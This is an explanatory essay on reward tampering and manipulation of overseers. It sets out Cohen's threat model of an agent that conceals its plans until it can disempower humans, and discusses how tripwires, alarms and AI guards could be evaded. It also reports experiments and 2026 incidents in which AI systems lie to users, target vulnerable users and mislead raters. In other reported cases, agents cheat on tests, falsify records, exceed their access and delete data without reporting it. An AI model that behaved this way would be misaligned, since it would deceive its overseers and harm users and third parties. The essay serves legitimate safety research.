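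Cohen has designed an agent that would not run the test even with a long horizon. It considers many hypotheses that fit its history reasonably well, and judges each plan by the hypothesis under which that plan would turn out worst. Some hypothesis will predict disaster for any plan unlike what the agent has done before, including holding up the paper, so the agent sticks to familiar actions. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident.

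An agent that no longer receives rewards can't run the test either. Cohen expects it to satisfy both models at once, by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it while raising the number on the box. Since both rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither aim would outweigh the other. He includes the counterfactual agents from Everitt's work in this group, because the safe policy they learn from presumably never interferes with the reward. Such an agent gives up some of its ability to learn its goal, so Cohen doubts that many developers would choose it without a strong reason.

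In the essay, Cohen also estimated that humanity had at most a 61% chance of surviving AI of this kind, even with deliberately optimistic numbers. Of this, 48 percentage points came from the chance that people would prevent anyone from deploying dangerous agents, and only 10 from the chance that every such agent would violate at least one of the argument's assumptions. These numbers are Cohen's personal judgments and are not derived from the argument.

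### Why people become a threat

The first four assumptions describe an agent whose goal is for its camera to register a 1. This goal gives it no reason to hurt or deceive anyone until it considers how people would respond to its actions.

A podcast host asked why the agent wouldn't just hack itself, since changing a line of code must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it would need to do both. If it only set its reward to the maximum, people would notice and might shut it down the next day, a bad result for an agent that counts rewards for years ahead. In the essay, he concludes that the agent must keep any such scheme undetectable until people are powerless to stop it. The earlier example of an agent that waits before tampering relies on the same reasoning.

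The agent would keep protecting its reward even after it had dealt with the people who wanted to shut it down. The host suggested that it could seal off its surroundings and keep showing paper to the camera, and Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If the agent expects a million years of maximum reward, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it, cutting that chance to one in ten million adds 0.9 years of expected reward. Because its reward is already at the maximum, the agent has nothing better to do than keep using energy and materials to protect it, and people need some of those to grow food. On this account, people would die partly because they could interfere and partly because they compete with the agent for resources.

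In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues worried that an agent might coerce or harm the people who supply its reward. Cohen's argument instead concerns anyone who could cut that reward off. An agent that still needs a person's approval can gain by frightening that person but not by killing them. The person loses this protection once the agent controls the reward itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, explicitly connects reward tampering to deception. An agent trained to maximize its reward until the end of time would want to stop people from turning it off or ending its tampering, so it would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. They conclude that the mere possibility of future tampering would give the agent a strong goal of preserving itself and incentives to deceive. They add that it might pursue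 its ordinary rewards before the takeover only to avoid suspicion.

A reward maximizer already has a motive to survive, and the prospect of tampering strengthens it, so the part about self-preservation adds less than it seems to. The part about deception matters more, because an agent would have no plan to hide if it intended to do honest work for its whole life.

But the possibility of tampering gives the agent a motive to deceive only if, as in the earlier example of waiting, the chance of success is good enough.

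### Switches, alarms and guards

One proposal for shutting the agent down in time is to make it plan as if nobody will ever press its off switch, so that it has no reason to stop people from pressing it. Cohen objects that the agent could still foresee being unplugged or bombed. It might also create a helper, a separate program that secures its reward. The helper would keep guarding the reward channel even after people turned off the original agent.

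Having a person approve every action doesn't remove the motive either. The agent would have to seize control through actions that look innocent, but Cohen points out that it would have to do this anyway. He seems too dismissive, because a person who checks every action will presumably notice more than one who only looks at the results. The check makes a takeover harder, though it also gives the agent a reason to deceive the person doing the checking.

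An alarm for tampering works better if the agent isn't trying to avoid it. Suppose people never give a reward above 0.9. If they can read the agent's predictions and see that it expects a reward of 1, they know it expects to tamper. Cohen thinks such an alarm, if reliable, would be very useful if people responded by shutting the agent down. If they instead designed the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, it would still tamper, but would give itself only as much reward as it could without setting off the alarm.

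The "trip wires" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have a similar weakness. Designers deliberately leave a flaw that an agent could exploit, and stop the agent if it does. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent that is capable enough might recognize the trap, avoid it, and do something harmful that is harder to spot.

Other AIs could also act as guards. Cohen argues that if the guards are reward maximizers too, a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This is plausible if the guards can check the offer. Otherwise, they have to consider that the agent might stop supplying their reward once it has control, because they could threaten it. A guard that earns 0.9 per step for reporting suspicious behavior would need to be more than 90% sure that the agent would keep its promise before accepting.

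### An agent and its operator in a sealed room

Two years before the AI Magazine paper, Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter had published a design meant to remove the motive for taking over the world. The agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* is called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it works in episodes:

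1. The operator enters the room and starts an episode, which locks the door.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward from 0 to 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent immediately receives 0 for every step left in the episode. Only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves, and may come back later for another episode.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has already received all of that reward. Even if it knew exactly how to seize power outside, doing so would not increase its reward for the episode.

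However, BoMAI could also explain its reward in two ways, as the number the operator types or as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both explanations fit its experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that favored the second might try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that would later change the stored number, in the mistaken belief that this could help. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects doesn't guarantee reassuring behavior, because the agent acts on what it believes.

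They solve this by penalizing hypotheses that use a lot of memory during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells make a hypothesis initially 1,024 times less likely. Between episodes, memory use is unlimited and carries no penalty. A hypothesis in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens can therefore use less penalized memory than one in which outside events change the current reward, because those events have to be tracked during the episode.

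Cohen and colleagues proved that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence was that, among better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, which is weak support for a claim about an agent that models the whole world. The result also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the early period, they argued informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it understood enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. BoMAI also needs far too much computation for anyone to build.

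### Manipulation inside the room

Sealing the room doesn't stop the agent from manipulating its operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 for a correct but difficult proof and 0.8 for a convincing but false one, it will print the false one.

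They didn't consider this dangerous, because people could keep adjusting the setup until it worked. For example, if operators discovered that one answer was wrong, they could ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. The agent is then rewarded for finding faults. It has no reason to protect its earlier answer, because it is no longer trying to maximize the earlier episode's reward.

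They took blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care what happens there, it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This is a good answer if the operator recognizes the threat and keeps calm, but it doesn't help an operator who already believes that a harmful course of action is a good idea.

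In the interview, Cohen said that the damage from manipulation would be limited to the operator's brain. That is too optimistic, because the operator can leave the room and act on what the agent said. If the agent has earned a high reward with a persuasive but faulty drug design, the operator may well have somebody make the drug. The operator could then cause harm that the agent wasn't aiming for.

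The short episodes protect the operator from slow changes, because BoMAI has no reason to spend one episode making the operator easier to please in a later one. But it learns from all its previous episodes, so it can discover which flattery or arguments work and use them within a single session. The sealed room therefore removes the reason to seize power outside it, but manipulating the operator remains an obvious shortcut.

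### The contented wirehead

Some people expect a successful wirehead to want very little, because an agent that can make itself perfectly satisfied seems to have no reason to conquer anything. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) uses a toy intelligence to explore what happens when an agent can modify its own utility function, and its title gives the conclusion.

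Cohen's comet example is one reply, since even a contented agent could lose its supply of reward. A podcast host raised another version of the objection, asking whether the agent could hack its memory to forget the times when it didn't get a reward of 1. Cohen replied that hacking its memory would not bring more reward under any hypothesis consistent with the agent's past experience. He added that once things are going extremely well, an agent has less reason to try something new and risky, such as taking its own computer apart.

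The contented wirehead is more plausible if the agent doesn't work out the consequences first. An agent that stumbled on a way to rewrite its goals might end up with a goal that needs no further action, and then do nothing. Designers might also be able to limit how much reward an agent can want. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping rewards, and noted that designers might need to cap the total instead of the reward per step.

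Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left, can collect at most 100 units of reward in total, and earns 0.6 per step honestly or 1 per step by tampering. It will reach the cap after 167 steps of honest work or 100 steps of tampering. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it gains nothing by tampering, and after reaching the cap it has no future reward to protect. Without the cap, tampering could bring it 1,000 instead of 600. But a cap on the total would work only if the agent couldn't tamper with the count, and the agent might still take over if it expected people to switch it off in the first 167 steps. The agent would also stop being useful once it reached the cap.

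### Short horizons

Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short horizon removes the motive to take over. If testing the camera uses up a large part of the time the agent cares about, the test isn't worth running. An agent that counts only the next hour of reward also probably can't take over in time.

The horizon has to be short compared with the time the agent would need to extend it. If the agent's period of concern ends when a clock sends a signal, the agent could break the clock so that the signal never comes. Cohen therefore advises designers to consider how long the agent would need to break the clock, as well as how long it would need to seize power.

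*MONA* (2025) studies a small version of the problem in a grid where an agent has to push a block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block it pushes in and loses 0.01 at every step. There are two blocks, so it can push one in front of the camera and then collect more than one reward. A second reward makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, which gives an agent that looks far enough ahead a reason to block the camera. An agent that considers only the next step has no such reason, because it would immediately lose 0.01.

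An agent that looks only one step ahead also has no reason to start pushing a distant block toward the hole. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an overseer with more foresight approves steps that seem likely to lead to good outcomes. This puts an overseer back into the reward channel, so the agent can gain by making a step look better than it is. Cohen considered a related design, in which people tell the agent how valuable each action is. He expected such an agent to behave much like one that imitates a person, and to be no more capable. A short horizon also protects only those who choose to use it, and Cohen thought many developers would want agents that plan for the long term.

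### Agents that don't try to get reward

The six assumptions describe an agent that thinks about where its reward comes from. Trained systems might not do this, a question that also arose in the earlier dispute over the robot arm that writes prime numbers. One of the podcast's hosts, who associated this objection with a post by the researcher Alex Turner, suggested that training may be less like giving a dog treats than like breeding from the best dog in each litter. The puppies could become excellent at the task without ever learning that anyone was selecting them.

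Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. It can do well only if it uses the first few plays of each game to find out what raises the score, then does more of that. Cohen considers this the same as trying to get reward, even if the agent regards the score only as evidence of success. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it in other settings too.

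The example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn about its goal from a signal as it acts, but not that the agent will want the signal for its own sake. A person can study how a game awards points and still not want points from cheating. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 work suggests that both sides are partly right. An agent that only treats reward as evidence behaves like a reward maximizer, as Cohen would expect, but Everitt and Hutter restricted such an agent so that it had no motive to tamper with the signal.

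The hosts also raised the example of evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making most of them care about doing so. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it hasn't yet had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world, he argued, could test an agent in imagined situations like this and correct it before they arose. This is a reasonable prediction about better training methods, but it depends on the model including the relevant situations and on the rewards in them favoring tampering.

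Cohen doesn't expect weaker agents to seize power. People will shut off an agent that can't take over if it does anything that looks bad, so it has a reason to behave. This assumes that people are watching. If overseers rarely check on an agent, it can gain reward through small acts of tampering or deception long before it could overpower anyone.

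## Experiments on language models that tamper with scores or mislead raters

Researchers can test some of these predictions on language models, the programs behind chatbots and most of today's AI agents. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful. Unlike AIXI, which receives its reward as an input and plans to get more of it, a language model usually doesn't receive its reward as an input. This difference affects how to interpret every experiment.

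### What reward does to a trained model

In the simplest training method, the model gives an answer *a* to a prompt *s*, a person or program scores the answer, and a separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers θ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, *r* is the reward, *b* is a running average of recent rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The reward determines how the model changes, but the model doesn't have to know about the reward or want it.

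The formula also strengthens only what the model has done. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own reward button on any evening, there is only a 0.1% chance that it will press the button at all during 1,000 evenings of training.

Participants in the old LessWrong discussions about reward buttons had noticed this. Besides the example of the robot arm that writes prime numbers, one comment described the code that adjusts a network as a means of building the AI, not really a part of it. An intelligent network would want to press its reward button only if it wanted exactly the change the press would make to it.

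Alex Turner made this into a general argument in 2022. Suppose people reward a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements when the reward arrives, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot finds out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, which wouldn't help a robot that wants trash in cans. It might even avoid the button to protect its goal, much as Yudkowsky's 2002 system removes its own reinforcement modules.

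Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He accepted that AIXI is a reward optimizer and would kill people and wirehead, but he denied that real training leads toward anything like AIXI.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce something that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

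Turner's critics mostly disputed how many systems his argument covers. He had limited it to methods like the one above, which don't plan ahead using a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Other commenters pointed out that it is reasonable to call reward the goal of a system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne were writing about systems of that kind.

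Turner later found a different weakness in his argument. He had assumed that a system would have no knowledge of reward early in training, so there would be no reasoning about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and this raises its score, training can make that reasoning more frequent. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted. He would accept that he was wrong if a model chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

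The objection is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, but it doesn't show that a particular model isn't one. That requires experiments, and most experiments can show what a model did but not why.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting set up a very simple form of tampering, in which a model grades its own work. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. They compared three conditions. The last column of the table gives approximate results for summarization.

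| Condition | What the model produces | What sets the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An outside score | Reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An outside score | Grade 0.55 higher than accuracy |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05 |

The second and third conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade counts, so comparing them isolates the effect of giving the model control of its reward. When the grade counted, Llama gave itself nearly full marks and mostly abandoned the task. The effect was much smaller on film reviews, where grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model that tampers doesn't always abandon the task.

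Africa and Ting attribute the gap of 0.55 in the Honest condition to overconfidence. Some of the gap may instead come from the outside score, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, even though a high grade from the model would be roughly accurate.

This is wireheading, but it doesn't deceive anyone, because nobody was relying on the grades and the models didn't try to hide them.

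The experiment also doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Africa and Ting used the training method in the formula above. A model that grades its own work will sometimes give a high grade without intending to cheat. That grade brings a high reward, so training makes high grades more common. A few hundred repetitions are enough to produce the result without any planning by the model. The experiment is good evidence that training will exploit a reward channel within easy reach, but it doesn't test whether a model would look for one.

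### Models that go after the scoring program

A 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to such a test. They trained a model on a series of tasks whose flawed rewards encouraged flattery at first and worse behavior later, and then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the experiment relied on a carefully designed series of tasks and still found serious tampering only very rarely.

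Turner regards this rarity as support for his view. It counts against the idea that a model will tamper as soon as it can. But the model tampered at least occasionally, and in a real training run the formula could then strengthen that behavior.

By 2026, agents were doing much more than this without a special series of tasks. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack grew out of joint projects to fool or tamper with the program that scored the test. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they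 had reached their answers.

The false records would have protected the tampering, like the curtain in front of the robot's taped-down button. The expected inspector was a program, but the records could also have deceived a person who read them.

The agents' behavior doesn't fit AIXI's rule very well, though. METR found that some of them took part in experiments that put their own task at risk, to learn something useful to the group. An agent that maximized only its own reward would not do this unless it expected to gain more reward than it risked. These agents seem to have been trying to beat the scoring program. Training could plausibly produce that aim, but it isn't the same as wanting reward.

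Anthropic gave a similar diagnosis of some of its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed failures in its own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, the models were too focused on their task, unlike a wirehead, which is indifferent to it.

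### Models trained on users' approval

Experiments on misleading people have produced clearer results than those on tampering. Williams and colleagues studied what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

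They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- Users with a problem such as drug addiction talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist.
- Users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool didn't work.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked about politics in a way that gave away their own opinions.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking conversations, users couldn't see that the tool had failed and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to persuade them the trip was a bad idea. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged simulated users to do the harmful things they wanted to do, because they gave it good ratings for this.

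Real people wouldn't all reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. As few as 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to identify those users from the information it had about them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. When the researchers presented it with two users who differed only in character, it gave them opposite kinds of reply.

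A developer would find this hard to notice. If one user in 50 gets harmful replies, the average conversation looks fine. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users.

Neither of two remedies fully solved the problem. Mixing ordinary safety training data into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot shifted from outright lies to subtler steering that was harder to detect.

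This experiment comes closest of any so far to Hutter's 2003 prediction that an agent will manipulate the people who reward it. The lie about the booking manipulates the overseer through deception, because it works only while the user believes it. Encouraging drug users is manipulation without much deception. The chatbot didn't learn to make threats, which Hutter also predicted, but it had little to threaten users with, since they could simply close it.

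The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about slower manipulation, in which an agent gradually changes what people like. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the chatbot did no more harm than in short ones. All the users were simulated, but the researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give similar ratings, which seems safe to assume.

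#### The chatbot's written reasoning

To learn more about the chatbot's motives, the researchers had it write out private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, even when it had to misread the situation to do so. It was often willing to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's supposed benefit, without saying so in its replies. It rarely wrote down a plainly harmful motive. When the researchers confronted it about treating users differently, it either broke off the conversation or admitted to tailoring its replies.

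Williams and colleagues called this motivated reasoning, a term Anthropic also used two years later for its own models. AIXI would pick the reply with the highest expected rating. The chatbot instead seems to have learned which replies to give to which people, and then produced reasons for them. But as the researchers warned, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answers, so it is only weak evidence about the model's motives.

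### Human raters who approve wrong answers

Simulated users may be easier to fool than people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains on the predictions.

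The researchers compared two models before and after this training, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote computer programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers. The readers saw which of two answers the model had chosen and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of a model had produced the work they were judging.

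The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using judgments of answers to this kind of question and the other using general preferences collected from a public chatbot website.

| | Questions, specific judgments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| People's error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
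| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. In the first column, the readers had to choose between two answers and did worse than chance. Neither group was being careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

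The question-answering model already made up evidence before the training, but afterwards this evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. After its training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people thought of.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding wrong answers, not from reinforcement learning itself.

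#### Deception without anyone to deceive

These people did not supply the reward during training. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its program passed two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues had chosen to imitate people's quick checks. The model became better at fooling people even though no person took part in that stage.

The model learned to write programs that pass a shallow check, which misleads people who check no further. It is therefore hard to describe what it learned as a plan to deceive its raters. For an owner deciding whether to trust a program, the effect is the same as if there were such a plan. But the early arguments predicted that an agent would deceive people because it knew they controlled its reward, and this model could become misleading without knowing that.

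In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed programs on purpose, and a method that reads a model's internal activity could pick out those programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, and it did hardly better than guessing. Their model may have been no better than the rater at recognizing a wrong program, in which case its internal activity would contain no sign of the error. The method might also have missed signs that were there.

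### Cheating by agents in 2026

Recent measurements cover far more capable systems, but they mostly count cheating of all kinds. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which agents had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. The institute counted an action as cheating if it took a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

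In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually tried and failed to get into AISI's own test systems from the open internet.

AISI also looked at whether models hid what they had done. When asked, the models didn't reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either. AISI doesn't assume this was concealment, though it could be, because a model may sincerely have thought the action was allowed. In other cases the model plainly knew about the rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions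 for itself.

There are also clearer cases of deception. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent misbehavior, lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent in the catalogue managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

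The most recent comparison between models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security startup Gray Swan, measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
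| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates don't separate wireheading from overseer manipulation. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that they combine tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent didn't touch any scoring program, and it is not clear that it deceived anyone, although its silence could have left people with a false impression.

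Gray Swan has separate tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users). Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. These tests come closer to measuring overseer manipulation, but they involve users, who may have no influence on the model's reward.

In tests like these, a good score normally doesn't change the model, so an agent gets no reward for cheating. If it cheats anyway, the cause is its earlier training, which may have given it a desire for high scores or only a set of shortcuts that used to work.

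### Telling an aim from a habit

Cawley (2026) covers Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The headline's warning about more serious settings is most convincing if models cheat because they are pursuing the score itself, since they would then have the same reason to cheat in any scored setting. If they have instead learned a shortcut on coding tasks, the cheating might be limited to those tasks.

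According to InternetUA, research that Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents.

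Agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with an empty record, 33% of them cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of this group cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An agent that wanted its work accepted should have avoided a method that had just been rejected, so this looks more like imitation than the pursuit of a reward. More agents, nearly all of them, copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", so an interest in being accepted may also have played a part.

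Telling models not to cheat is another way to probe their motives. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

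This drop is hard to interpret because either of two motives could produce it. A model trying to follow the user's wishes would stop cheating because the user objected, while a model trying only to pass would stop because cheating now meant failure, unless it predicted that the cheating would go undetected. Neither motive explains well why four models cheated more often under instructions against cheating. Perhaps mentioning the shortcuts made the models more likely to consider them.

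A better test would change only what a model believes about its grader. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, whose article describes the same work, therefore trained models on invented documents to make them believe that the grader rewards behavior that conflicts with, for example, users' wishes or the law. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior follows the grader.

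For the cleaning robot, this would mean giving it convincing documents stating that the inspector gives full marks for dusty floors, while the owner still wants clean ones. A robot that worked for the inspector's marks would start leaving dust, while one that cleaned out of habit would keep cleaning.

Researchers can deliberately produce a model that behaves like the second robot. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, they taught a model about various errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Reward had never strengthened those particular behaviors, so habit in the narrow sense can't explain them. The model was using its beliefs about the reward to decide what to do. This shows that a language model can have such an aim, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

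Højmark and colleagues studied ordinary training by applying their test to versions of a model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and looking for changes in whom it tried to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. One open model is not enough to overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't turn every language model into a reward seeker.

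Even a clear positive result on the belief test would leave one part of the early arguments untested. A model might follow its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because it expects approval to help it achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The test would give the same result in both cases, but only a model that values approval for its own sake would have a reason to wirehead once it could approve its own work.
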